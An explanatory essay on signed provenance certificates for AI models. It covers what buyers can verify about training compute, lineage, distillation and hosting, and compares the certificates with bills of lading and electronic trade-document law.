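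Leftover rows can also show whether a model was built from an earlier one. Financial Express reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code builds on weights from the Hopper era but has a small part that matches a B200 or B300, which suggests that Moonshot added that part later on newer machines. If A claimed "no earlier model" but had started from someone else's open model, the leftover rows in its file might match that model's rows exactly.

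They would not reveal a late start, in which A presents its weights from day 19 as random, because the surviving rows would still match the seed A actually used.

### Distillation leaves less to compare

Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reported in July 2026 that White House officials had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3 and of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware. Moonshot had not publicly replied at the time. K3's published weights later provided some evidence about the hardware, but they are much less informative about distillation.

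A distilled model need not contain any of its teacher's weights, so D might find no correlation between the two models' weights and no shared starting values. Distillation transfers behaviour, but similar behaviour can have innocent explanations. A model that repeats a competitor's characteristic phrases, or even gives the competitor's name as its own, may have picked these up from web pages that quote the competitor's answers.

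Observers therefore rely on indirect signs. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) notes that K3 scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in an independent British test of cyber skills, and was also weaker in mathematics. It suggests that distillation could explain these gaps. A developer who focused on the popular benchmarks could also produce them without distillation. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* acknowledges that nobody outside the company knows how much of K3's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

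The company that runs the teacher model has better evidence, because it can see which accounts sent unusually many requests and what they asked. But its logs would show only that somebody collected answers, not that a particular model was trained on them. A buyer like D has no access to the logs. If C had distilled B's version and entered "none" under teacher models, D could suspect the omission but would have little chance of proving it from the file.

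### Which entries D can check

| Certificate entry | What D can learn from the weights | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Parent model named | Strong confirmation, if the parent's weights are available | How much training separates the two |
| "No earlier model" | A contradiction, if D finds the real parent | Whether an unpublished parent exists |
| Teacher models | At most grounds for suspicion | Whether the developer used one |
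| Training data | Sometimes a contradiction, if the model recites undeclared text | Whether undeclared text is absent, and any licence |
| Chip type | Sometimes a contradiction, if starting values survive | Which chips did the training, and how many |
| Training compute | The number of parameters | The number of tokens |

A buyer can overestimate the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model by using its total parameter count. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion at a time, so putting the total into the architecture-based formula would overstate its compute by a factor of about 27.

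The number of training tokens can't be read directly from the weights file. If A claimed 5×10²⁴ FLOP, D could compare the model's test scores with those of similar models to judge whether the figure is plausible, but better data or a more efficient method could also explain unexpectedly high scores.

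## What happens to a certificate when the model is sold, modified or hosted?

D can't determine the token count from the weights, so it needs A's certificate. The certificate has to reach D through B and C, who both changed the model after A signed the certificate.

A certificate should be transferable along with a model's weights, but valid only for that model. A should be able to give both to B, B to C, and C to D. If C attached A's certificate to a model that someone else had trained on pirated books, the digests wouldn't match and D would reject it.

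A certificate is a file, so B can give C a copy and keep one, and a hundred buyers can have A's certificate at once. That does no harm while the certificate only records facts, though it would matter if possession gave a legal right that only one person could have. A plain sale therefore needs no new paperwork. If D resold the unchanged model file to a hospital, the hospital could repeat D's checks with the same three certificates.

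### Evidence that convinces people who were not there

Anyone who has A's public key can verify A's signature, however many times the certificate has changed hands. A tag made with a shared secret key doesn't have this property. Suppose A and B share a key, and A uses it to make a tag for its compute figure. B knows the tag came from A because B didn't make it. D can't tell, because B could have made the same tag. A could use this method to authenticate its figure to B without giving B any proof to show other people.

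An audit that relies on unpredictable questions has a similar limit. Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 of A's training steps, A answers correctly for each, and the auditor sends D a transcript. The transcript would look the same if the auditor had secretly told A the questions in advance, letting A compute only those steps honestly and invent the rest. Interactive zero-knowledge proofs have this property by design. Anyone who can choose the questions first can write a convincing transcript, so the transcript reveals nothing.

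The auditor can sign the outcome, but D then has to trust the auditor. A can instead replace the auditor with the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, hashing everything it has committed to and using the result to select the questions. D can repeat the hash to confirm that A didn't choose the questions itself. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses this heuristic to produce short proofs about a converted version of the DeepSeek language model.

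Selecting steps with a hash instead of an auditor lets A try more than once. If 1% of A's steps are false and the hash selects 1,000 steps, A has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of escaping detection on each attempt. A could change an irrelevant detail in its record and hash it again until the selection missed every false step. This would take about 23,000 attempts on average, which is little work for a computer. With 8,800 selected steps, the chance per attempt would fall to about 4×10⁻³⁹, far too low for retrying to work.

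A could also derive the questions from a random number that an independent service publishes at a fixed time. If A time-stamps its commitments before then, it gets only one attempt, and D can check both the time-stamp and the number years later.

A chip's report describes its machine at one moment. The verifier normally sends the chip a fresh random number to include in the report, which shows that the report isn't an old one being reused. D didn't send that number, so D needs a timestamp or a signed statement from the verifier showing when the chip made the report.

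### Passport or background check

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* as an informational document in January 2023. It distinguishes "evidence", which the device signs, from an "attestation result", which a verifier signs after examining the evidence.

In the passport model, the device's owner sends the evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result, and shows it to anyone who asks, much as a traveller shows a passport so that border officers don't have to examine a birth certificate. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence directly and forwards it to a verifier, as an employer might contact the university named on a job application.

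| | Passport | Background check |
|---|---|---|
| What D receives | The verifier's signed result | The chips' own reports |
| When the verifier examines the reports | Once, for A | Whenever D asks |
| Who sees the reports | The verifier | The verifier and every later holder |
| Flaws discovered since 2026 | D may not hear of them | The verifier can take them into account |

In both models D has to trust the verifier, but it can store one public key instead of deciding which chip makers to trust. The IETF document warns that evidence can contain sensitive information. A's reports would describe the software on 625 machines, and A might not want every later owner of the AI model to see that.

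The background check is most useful when the device is still running and can produce a new report. A's chips can't report again on a run that ended in February 2026, but a verifier could still judge the old reports by newer standards and reject those from firmware that researchers had since broken. A could get most of the benefits of both approaches by passing on the signed result and leaving the original reports with the verifier for re-examination. The IETF also describes a mixed arrangement where a relying party has the evidence checked and returns the result to the device's owner, who can then show it to others. C and D could then also use a check that B paid for.

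An attestation result can be as simple as a yes or no. A "passed" result means that A's machines met the verifier's policy, but it doesn't give D a compute figure to add to B's 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP. To be useful to D, the result would have to contain the digest of the final weights, the token count or FLOP, and the counting rules.

### When the model changes

Any change to the weights changes the digest, so a company that modifies the model has to sign a new certificate that cites the digest of the parent model's weights.

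| Event | New certificate? | Compute to add |
|---|---|---|
| C sells the file unchanged | No | None |
| C fine-tunes B's version | Yes, with one parent | C's fine-tuning |
| C compresses its own version | Yes, with one parent | Usually almost none |
| C averages two models' weights | Yes, with two parents | Everything in both parents' histories, counted once |
| C trains a separate adapter | Yes, for the adapter, with B's model as parent | C's adapter training |
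| C distils a model | Yes, with the teacher named | The new model's own training, and any private synthetic data |

Compression is the easiest of these links to verify. If C's certificate for the compressed copy gave the digest 15f8…6ac7, the software release and every setting, D could compress the original and see whether it got the same file. Liu and Tsai's experiment with published copies suggests that this often works when the settings are known. D would need the original, though, which a buyer of the compressed copy may not have. Ordinary file compression is even easier to verify, because unzipping the file restores the original bytes and digest.

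An adapter leaves the base model's file unchanged, so D would receive two files with two digests. C2PA suggests two ways to record the combination. The record can treat the adapter as a fine-tuned model whose ingredients are the base model and the new data, or it can list the adapter and the base model as two models working together. The first record is shorter, but its reader has to know that an adapter can't run alone. C2PA has not yet given guidance on how to record several models working together. C also has to count the compute used by the whole base model, because the training text passes through all of it. Counting only the adapter's parameters could understate the compute by a factor of more than a hundred.

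### Adding up the chain

D's total is a sum over the model's ancestry:

**total training compute = the sum of the compute added in each distinct certificate**

The word "distinct" matters when somebody merges models. Suppose Modifier E also fine-tuned A's model, using 0.8×10²⁴ FLOP, and C averaged E's weights with its own. C's version has a history of 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP and E's has 8.8×10²⁴. Adding these gives 1.93×10²⁵, which counts A's run twice. D should list the certificates by digest and count each once, for a total of 1.13×10²⁵. D can't do this if the certificates state only cumulative totals, because they wouldn't show how much the two histories overlap.

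Now suppose B refuses to hand over its certificate, perhaps because the figure would show competitors how much B spent. D adds A's 8×10²⁴ and C's 1×10²⁴ and gets 9×10²⁴, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. D can tell that a certificate is missing, because C's certificate names b42d…e310 as the parent and none of D's certificates describes that model. But D knows only that the total is at least 9×10²⁴, and B's missing 1.5×10²⁴ is enough to cross the threshold.

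If A's certificate were missing, the known minimum would be 2.5×10²⁴, which is almost useless. A gate like the one Tan and colleagues propose could quarantine a model with an incomplete chain, but D would still have to ask for the missing certificate.

An auditor could keep B's figure private by reading all three certificates and signing only the total. D would then have to trust the auditor's addition as well as the three companies' figures. D also couldn't correct for overlap if somebody later merged the model with another model descended from A's.

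None of this reveals a parent that nobody declared, which D could find only by comparing the weights with those of known models.

### Withdrawing or correcting a certificate

A can't recall a certificate that D already has. The signature on D's copy stays valid even if A announces that the figure was wrong, so D has to check separately whether A still vouches for the certificate.

The usual way to withdraw a certificate is through a status list, which website certificates also use. The issuer publishes a signed, dated list of the serial numbers it has withdrawn, and each certificate contains its serial number and the list's address. D's software can download the whole list, so A doesn't learn which certificate D was checking. D has to check three lists, because A, B and C each maintain their own, and decide how old a list it will accept. If A went out of business, its last list would stay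 online and might look reassuring, but the date would show that nobody was updating it.

D also needs a rule for when it can't reach the list. Accepting the certificate anyway would let an attacker hide a withdrawal by blocking the connection, while refusing it would let an outage at A stop D's work. Chueayen designed receipts that anyone with the issuer's public key can check offline. This is convenient for a record that has to last for years, but an offline check can't reveal that the issuer has since withdrawn the record.

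Suppose that in January 2027 A finds that its chips ran at 45% utilisation, not 37.4%. Its figure should have been 9.6×10²⁴ FLOP, and D's total should be 1.21×10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.05×10²⁵. A signs a replacement certificate for the same weights, in which it identifies the old certificate and gives the reason for the change.

B's certificate contains the digest of A's old certificate, and C's contains the digest of B's. If B had to issue a new certificate to cite A's replacement, C would have to issue one to cite B's. In a chain of ten companies, a correction by the first would require the other nine to issue new certificates, and some of them may no longer exist. It is simpler to leave the later certificates unchanged and have D's software follow the link from A's old certificate to its replacement. D should keep the old certificate, because it proves what A had signed when D bought the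 model.

A withdrawal affects B's and C's certificates less than one might expect. B certified that it added 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP to the model with digest 7c1e…09af, and that stays true whatever A got wrong. Only the totals that depend on A's figure change:

| What happens to A's certificate | What D can still use |
|---|---|
| A corrects the figure | The new figure, plus B's and C's additions |
| A withdraws the figure without replacing it | A minimum of 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP |
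| Researchers break the chips behind A's evidence | A's signed figure, without the hardware's support |
| A admits that it started from another company's model | A minimum, until that company's figure is known |

A correction can matter as much to B as to D. If A found that its utilisation had been 15%, its compute figure would fall to 3.2×10²⁴ FLOP, a third of which is about 1.07×10²⁴. B's modification would then exceed the European Commission's one-third threshold, and B might have provider duties that it had reasonably believed it didn't have.

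A knows that it sold to B but may never have heard of D. Notices could reach D if each sale contract required the seller to forward them down the chain. D could also subscribe to a transparency log and ask for new entries about the three digests it relies on.

These arrangements work for honest mistakes, but a company that signed a false figure on purpose has no reason to withdraw it. D then needs statements from others, such as an auditor who withdraws its opinion or a regulator that publishes a finding. A log could accept these statements and attach them to the same digest. If anyone could file an objection, though, competitors might file false ones, so D would still have to decide whose objections to accept.

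### Models that D never downloads

If C only lets D use the model over the internet, C could give D all three certificates, each accurate, and then answer D's requests with a cheaper model. C could also update the certified model and forget to issue a certificate for the new version.

A signed receipt with each answer would help only a little in showing which model produced it. In Chueayen's format, the issuer fills in the model's name, and the draft states that a valid receipt doesn't establish that the named model ran. C2PA's guidance would let a host list the model's credential as an ingredient of each output, but this is also the host's own statement. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes another kind of seal for hosted responses, along with a register.

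Isolated hardware could report which weights a machine has loaded. The background-check model suits this well, because D can ask the running machine for a new report at any time. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that current isolated hardware is typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. A's weights take up about 200 gigabytes, so size would be less of an obstacle for C's version.

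Other methods fingerprint the calculation itself. *TOPLOC* records a compact digest of a model's intermediate results as it answers. In tests on several types of chip, it detected every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms. Checking the digest means repeating the calculation with the model's weights, so an auditor given access to a closed model could do it but D could not. Researchers from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems designed CommitLLM, in which a provider runs an open-weight model on its usual chips, commits to what it did, and submits to audits. They think statistical fingerprints are too easy to fool and zero-knowledge proofs need too much computation for everyday use.

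### FlashProve

The AI developer Anthropic has worked on reducing the computing resources those proofs require. Its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL and MIT, among others. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. After it answers a request, it can generate a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced the answer. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the answer, without seeing the weights.

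Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* report the company's own measurements:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, repeated after roughly 16 million requests |
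| Commitment that the customer downloads | 6.5 MB |
| Generating proofs on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of one proof | About 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Chip time, compared with running the model normally | About 70 to 95 times as much |

According to Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only previous proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds, though the two tests may not have used the same hardware.

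Proving every answer would still be impractical. If D sent a million requests a day, each day's proofs would total 19 terabytes and take about 197 days to check on one 24-thread machine. D could instead ask for proofs of a random sample of answers, chosen after it had received them. If C used a cheaper model for 10% of requests, checking 50 answers would detect the substitution 99.5% of the time. The 50 proofs would take about eight minutes to generate on C's chip and 14 minutes to check on D's computer.

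The FlashProve prototype could not do this for the model in the example, because it supports only mixture-of-experts models and A's model uses all its parameters on every token. It also covers at most 1,024 tokens of text, far less than many conversations. The proof hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

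A more basic difficulty is that FlashProve proves an integer-arithmetic version of the model, and its standard mode requires the model to always choose its highest-scoring token. Providers normally use floating-point arithmetic and often add some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer version's top choice at every position. An honest provider running the usual software would therefore fail a strict check. A looser setting accepts some deviations, but it doesn't establish how the provider generated the text. Ticong also points out that a proof covers only the tokens selected for checking, so D would have to make sure the proof covered the whole reply.

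The security guarantees are also partial. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove properties of the protocol and of a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier that customers would use has no such proof, although it agreed with the reference verifier on every test. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system.

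D must also get the commitment from somebody other than the service it is checking, because a dishonest host could publish a commitment to the cheaper model. C's certificate would be a natural place for it, if C certified the integer version as a compressed descendant of 15f8…6ac7 and put the FlashProve commitment next to that version's digest. A proof would then connect an answer to C's model, and the certificates would connect that model to A's figure of 8×10²⁴ FLOP, but the proof would add no evidence that the figure was right.

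No provider offers this yet. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve. According to Ticong, the public code repository describes it as an unmaintained research artefact.

### Could certificates be sold without the model?

In many countries a wind farm receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. A company that buys the certificate can describe its own consumption as renewable even though its power comes from the ordinary grid. This works because electricity from different generators is interchangeable once it reaches the grid. A registry cancels each certificate when somebody claims it, so that two companies can't count the same megawatt-hour.

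Selling a certificate separately from its model would defeat the certificate's purpose, because models aren't interchangeable. Suppose developer A sold its "licensed books" claim to a company that had trained on pirated books. The sale might compensate A for buying licences, but the other company's model could still recite the pirated books, and its buyers would still have any legal problems that came with that. A buyer wants to know how the particular file it will run was made. Binding the certificate to a digest of that file prevents this kind of trade.

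If A published its weights for free, D could download them and buy the certificate for that same file separately, from A or an auditor. A could then recover the cost of producing evidence from the people who need it, and hobbyists wouldn't have to pay. But some modifiers would skip the purchase, and their customers would receive an incomplete chain of certificates. A could reduce this problem by selling the certificate to anyone who could quote the digest 7c1e…09af, so that D could get the missing one itself.

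A government that capped training compute could issue permits and let developers trade them, as some countries do for carbon emissions. Each permit would allow a developer to use a certain number of FLOP. A certificate records how many FLOP the developer used to train a particular model, so it would have to stay with that model for the regulator to work out how many permits the developer owed.

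## Could a model certificate be a transferable document in law?

Some trade documents pass legal rights from one owner of a cargo to the next, but under present law A's certificate almost certainly isn't one of them. If it were, D could hold A to its compute figure even though D bought the model from C and has no contract with A. Documents that carry rights contain a promise, usually to hand over goods or pay money, while A's certificate only records facts about a model. No court or legislature appears to have considered the question for AI models, so applying these rules to A's certificate is reasoning by analogy.

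### What a bill of lading does

Suppose an exporter loads 1,000 tonnes of wheat onto a ship, and the carrier gives the exporter a bill of lading. *The Bill of Lading on the Blockchain* (Shope, 2021) describes the bill's three traditional functions. It is a receipt for the wheat, evidence of the contract to carry it, and a document of title, which means the carrier must deliver the wheat to whoever the bill entitles to it.

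The third function lets strangers trade. The exporter doesn't want to give up the wheat before the buyer pays, and the buyer doesn't want to pay for wheat that may never have left port. The exporter can send the bill to an agent or bank near the buyer, which hands it over in exchange for the money. The buyer then presents the bill at the port and collects the wheat. If the bill is made out "to order", the buyer can also sell the wheat while it is at sea, by indorsing the bill (signing it over) and handing it to somebody else. A "straight" bill names one recipient, and nobody can sell the cargo by passing the bill on.

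English law took its rule on transferring bills of lading from merchants' practice. In Lickbarrow v Mason, which ended in 1794, a buyer had resold a cargo by indorsing the bills of lading and then gone bankrupt without paying the seller. The seller tried to stop the goods before they arrived. A jury found that merchants treated the transfer of such a bill as a transfer of the goods, and the people who had bought the bills in good faith won.

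A warehouse receipt does a similar job for goods in storage. In the United States, it is a document of title under Article 7 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model text that each state enacts for itself. In Britain, it is not a document of title at common law, according to the *Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* (2023) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). But a warehouse may in practice refuse to release goods without it.

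Most of the other papers that accompany a cargo only give information:

| Document | What it records | Does the holder need it to claim something? |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of lading, to order | Goods that a carrier received | Yes, the goods |
| Warehouse receipt | Goods that a warehouse received | Often, the goods |
| Air waybill | Goods that an airline received | No, the airline delivers to the person named |
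| Certificate of origin | The country that produced the goods | No |
| Inspection certificate | What an inspector found | No |

A customs officer may charge a lower tariff because of a certificate of origin, and a buyer may refuse to pay without an inspection certificate, but owning either document doesn't give anyone a right to the cargo. According to DSIT, a document such as a bill of lading is said to "embody" an obligation, while other documents are only evidence of it.

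A's certificate looks most like the documents in the last two rows. It shows D where the model came from and how A made it, as those documents do for wheat.

### What the holder gains

Under the UK's *Carriage of Goods by Sea Act 1992*, the lawful holder of a bill of lading can sue the carrier as if the holder had been a party to the contract of carriage. A trader who buys the wheat mid-voyage can therefore sue a carrier it has never dealt with for water damage. The transfer also ends the previous holder's right to sue, so the carrier faces one claimant at a time. D would like the same right to sue A.

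A lawful holder is someone who became the holder in good faith. Good faith can protect a holder's ownership, as it did in Lickbarrow, where the buyers kept the goods despite the unpaid seller's claim, although a bill for stolen wheat doesn't normally defeat the true owner's claim. It can also protect a holder who relies on what the bill says, because the carrier can't tell a good-faith holder that its own bill was wrong. Nobody disputes that D owns its copy of A's certificate, so D cares only about whether what A signed is true.

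English law took over a century to settle whether a carrier is bound by a bill of lading for goods that were never loaded. In 1851, an English court held in Grant v Norway that a shipowner was not bound when the ship's master signed for silk that had never come aboard. Parliament responded with the *Bills of Lading Act, 1855* (Irish Statute Book), which made the bill conclusive evidence of shipment, but only against the person who signed it. The signer could escape liability by showing that the error was not his fault, and the Act did not protect a holder who actually knew that the goods had not been loaded. The 1992 Act binds the carrier itself, provided that the signer was the master or had the carrier's express, implied or apparent authority.

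The UK Parliament's *Carriage of Goods by Sea Act 1971* (1971) adopted the Hague-Visby Rules, an international code that extends this to the description of the cargo. A bill must show the identifying marks, the quantity or weight, and the apparent condition of the goods. The carrier may prove to the other original party that an entry was wrong, but may not do so once the bill has passed to a third party acting in good faith.

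Suppose the bill for the wheat states 1,000 tonnes, but the crew loaded only 900 and the ship delivers 900. Against a trader who bought the bill in good faith, the carrier can't use evidence that it never received the other 100 tonnes. It is liable for the shortfall, which at $300 a tonne would cost it $30,000.

The Rules limit this burden on carriers. A carrier need not state a quantity that it reasonably suspects is wrong or has no reasonable means of checking. If the shipper supplied a false weight, the carrier must still pay the holder, but the shipper must then reimburse the carrier for the loss.

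The person who passes on the document also makes promises. In the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 7-507*, that state's version of a UCC rule, anyone who transfers a document of title for value makes three warranties, unless the parties agree otherwise:

- The document is genuine.
- The transferor knows of no fact that would impair its validity or worth.
- The transfer is rightful and fully effective.

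These warranties are in addition to any warranty about the goods. They protect only the immediate purchaser, and an intermediary who merely handles the paper doesn't make them.

A holder's rights can also expire quickly. In *Fimbank Plc v KCH Shipping Co Ltd* (2024), decided by the UK Supreme Court, a Maltese bank had financed a coal purchase and alleged that it held the bills of lading as security. It claimed that the carrier had released the coal to people who had no right to it and did not present the bills. The ship unloaded in April 2018, and the bank began arbitration two years later. The Hague-Visby Rules allow one year to bring such a claim, and the bank lost at every level. A one-year deadline suits cargo, which the receiver can weigh and inspect on arrival, but a false training log might come to light only when an employee talks, years after D bought the model.

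### How an electronic record can count as the original

A paper bill of lading works because only one person can hold it at a time, which Shope calls the "guarantee of singularity". If a seller could email the bill to two buyers, both could claim the cargo. DSIT cites an industry estimate that more than 99% of the roughly 16 million original bills that ocean carriers issued in 2020 were on paper. One reason is that lawyers in Britain long held that nobody could possess an electronic file.

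In 2017, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) published the Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records, a template for national laws. Under it, an electronic record can replace a paper document if a reliable method identifies it as the authoritative record, keeps its contents intact, and gives one identifiable person exclusive control of it from creation until it ceases to have effect. This control takes the place of physical possession. When a carrier delivers goods covered by such a record, the holder surrenders control, and nobody can use the record again.

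Britain wrote its own version, the UK Parliament's *Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023* (2023). A reliable system has to do five things:

1. distinguish the document from any copies
2. protect it against unauthorised alteration
3. prevent more than one person from exercising control at the same time
4. let whoever is able to exercise control prove it
5. ensure that a transfer deprives the previous controller of control

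The Act doesn't prescribe a technology. A court judging whether a system is reliable can consider its rules, its security, any independent audits and any applicable industry standard. DSIT explains that people who share a key can all have control, as long as they can't use it independently to transfer the document to two different buyers. People acting jointly count as one person.

Shope describes how a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common, could meet such requirements. The carrier signs the bill over to the shipper's public key, the shipper signs it over to the buyer's, and anyone can follow the signatures back to the carrier. This is close to the chain of signatures in the specimen certificates, but the ledger also determines who holds the bill now. An ordinary central database could do that too, and Shope writes that many blockchain systems at the time were really just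 slower and more expensive databases.

In American law, Article 7 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) covers electronic bills of lading and warehouse receipts and has its own test of control. Article 12, which the UCC's sponsors added in 2022, covers many other digital assets that one person can control. According to *Corporate and Commercial Flashpoints June 2025* (IICLE, 2025), a legal education institute's summary for Illinois lawyers, the controller under Article 12 must have exclusive power over the record, be able to transfer that power, lose it on transfer, and be able to prove they hold it.

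Article 12 has its own good-faith holder, the "qualifying purchaser". The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *336.12-102 Definitions* requires this person to obtain control of the record for value, in good faith, and without notice of anyone else's property claim to it. Such a purchaser takes the record free of those claims, but this protects only ownership and doesn't make the record's contents true.

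### Testing A's certificate

Under the British Act, a document qualifies only if its paper equivalent is of a type commonly used in at least one part of the UK in trading, transporting or financing goods, and if someone must possess that paper document to claim performance of an obligation. A's certificate fails the possession requirement because A promises nothing in it, so D can't present it to A and demand a model, a payment or an audit.

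The certificate probably fails the other requirement too. No trade custom for model certificates exists yet, and it is doubtful whether a downloaded file of weights counts as "goods". The certificate also falls outside the American definition of a document of title, which requires a record that a bailee (someone who holds another person's goods, such as a carrier or warehouse) issues or receives as an instruction. A holds nothing for D, which already has the weights on its own servers.

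The technical conditions are easier to satisfy but would do harm:

| Condition | Bill of lading | A's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct from copies | Stops a seller from using a copy to sell the cargo twice | Possible, but a copy proves as much as the original |
| Protected against alteration | Keeps the quantity and terms fixed | A's signature already does this |
| One controller at a time | Gives the carrier one person to deliver to | B, C and D all rely on the figure at once |
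| Transfer removes control | Stops the seller from claiming the cargo | B still has the model and may still need the figure |
| Surrender ends it | The carrier has delivered | D needs it for as long as D runs the model |

B needs A's figure to show that it isn't a provider under EU law. If B had to give up the certificate when it sold the model to C, it would lose that evidence. The Act would let B keep a copy, and DSIT confirms that keeping one isn't the same as keeping control. But a copy with A's valid signature is all B needs, so the exclusive "original" would have no purpose.

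The Act also provides that reading a document doesn't count as using it. DSIT gives the example of a dock worker, who doesn't gain control of a bill of lading by consulting it to check what to unload. Control matters more than reading for a bill of lading, but D only reads A's certificate and checks its signature, so control of the certificate is incidental.

If A issued its certificate as a token on a system that gave one person at a time exclusive control, the token might well be a "controllable electronic record" under Article 12, which isn't limited to goods or promises. D could then become a qualifying purchaser and defeat a rival's claim to own the token. But the certificate may still be false, and the token would give D no claim against A and no right to the weights.

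Commercial practice might change this. Merchants treated the bill of lading as a document of title before the courts did, and DSIT notes that a type of document outside the Act today could come within it if a custom of requiring possession developed. If a storage company held A's unreleased weights and gave them only to whoever surrendered A's certificate, the certificate would embody a promise to deliver and would start to resemble a warehouse receipt. Unlike wheat, though, the weights would stay with the storage company after delivery, and anyone who had collected them earlier might still have them too. The holder would have a right to a copy, which doesn't need a single owner.

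### What could still be borrowed

The case for treating A's certificate only as evidence is therefore strong. Even if Parliament added model certificates to the Act, exclusive control would hinder the people who rely on them. But not all of the rules that help a good-faith holder depend on exclusive control, and two of them address D's problem, which is that D has no recourse if the figure A signed is wrong.

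Conclusive statements are the harder of the two to apply to model certificates. In the wheat example, the holder wants the court to treat the bill as true, and the carrier wants to show that it was false. D, by contrast, would need to show that the certificate is false. If A used 8×10²⁴ FLOP and signed for 5×10²⁴, a rule that barred everyone from disputing the signed figure would defeat D's complaint.

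What D needs is the result that the rule achieves for the wheat buyer, which is to be put in the position it would have been in had the statement been true. A's equivalent would be a promise to make its figure good. If the model turns out to be above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold when the certificates put it below, A would pay what that costs D, such as the extra legal work or the price of switching to another model. Some features of the shipping rule would transfer directly:

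- A couldn't defend itself by showing that it had made an honest mistake.
- A couldn't disown the certificate because an employee had signed it without permission, if A had let that employee appear to have authority.
- A correction issued after D bought the model wouldn't cancel D's claim.

This would be harsh on honest developers if the promise covered an exact number, since nobody measures training compute that precisely. A promise about the stated interval would be fairer. In the earlier example of an honest correction, A raised its figure from 8×10²⁴ to 9.6×10²⁴ FLOP. The new figure is inside the original interval of 5.6×10²⁴ to 10.4×10²⁴, so A would owe nothing. If A had signed for 5×10²⁴ with the same 30% margin, the interval would be 3.5×10²⁴ to 6.5×10²⁴. The true figure of 8×10²⁴ is outside it, so A would have to pay.

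This protection may lead issuers to certify less. Carriers faced the same pressure, and the Hague-Visby Rules deal with it by requiring them to issue a bill with certain entries on demand, while excusing entries they can't check. Nobody can oblige A to issue a certificate, so strict liability might lead A to leave the compute line blank. The excuse for unchecked entries is still worth copying, because B can't verify A's token count and should not have to vouch for it. The specimen certificates already work this way.

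An auditor could take the carrier's place. If an auditor signed the certificate and relied partly on data from A, D would claim against the auditor. A would then reimburse the auditor for losses caused by errors in that data, as a shipper reimburses a carrier. D would have to pursue only one company, and the auditor would have a reason to check A's records and solvency.

A buyer who knows a statement is false shouldn't profit from it, and the 1855 Act already excluded a holder with actual notice. But the law would need to define good faith carefully, because D can test a model in ways that a wheat trader can't test a cargo at sea. If D found starting values in the weights that pointed to a faster chip than the one in A's certificate, A would argue that D had been warned. A rule that removed protection on suspicion alone would reward buyers who didn't test. The 1855 test of actual notice avoids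 most of that problem.

### Promises from the seller

Transferor warranties are easier to adopt, because C and D already have a contract and can write them into it. The wording in section 7-507 would need additions. The table applies its warranties to C's sale to D, as if A's certificate were a document of title:

| Problem with A's certificate | Would C have broken a warranty? |
|---|---|
| A thief forged it with A's stolen key, and C didn't know | Yes, it isn't genuine |
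| A signed a false figure, and C didn't know | No |
| A signed a false figure, and C knew | Yes, C knew of a fact that impaired its worth |
| C had promised B not to pass it on | Possibly, the transfer may not be rightful |

The protection in the forgery row is useful to D because a certificate forged with a stolen key passes every signature check. But section 7-507 does not protect D when A lies and everyone after it is honest, which is the case that has troubled D from the start. The seller bears the risk of forgery, but the buyer bears the risk that a genuine document is false, unless the seller knew.

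D could ask C for warranties beyond the statutory minimum. C could warrant that it has handed over every certificate it received, that the model it started from had the digest b42d…e310, and that its own entries are accurate, all of which it can check. C could obtain matching warranties from B, including one that B compared A's weights with the digest in A's certificate.

Because these warranties reach only the immediate purchaser, D would claim against C, C against B, and B against A. The chain works if every company is solvent and every contract contains the same promise. If B has gone out of business, C bears a loss that A caused. C would therefore probably refuse to warrant A's figure outright, since it would be insuring 8×10²⁴ FLOP of another company's work to sell 1×10²⁴ of its own.

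### A direct promise from A

A could bypass the chain and promise D directly by stating in its certificate that it warrants the figure to everyone who acquires the model together with the certificate in good faith. Since 1999, English law has allowed third parties to enforce a contract term made for their benefit. The contract can identify them as a class, so A's contract with B could cover later buyers whom A can't yet name. Whether a court would enforce such a term for a buyer three sales away would depend on the term's wording and the law governing the contract.

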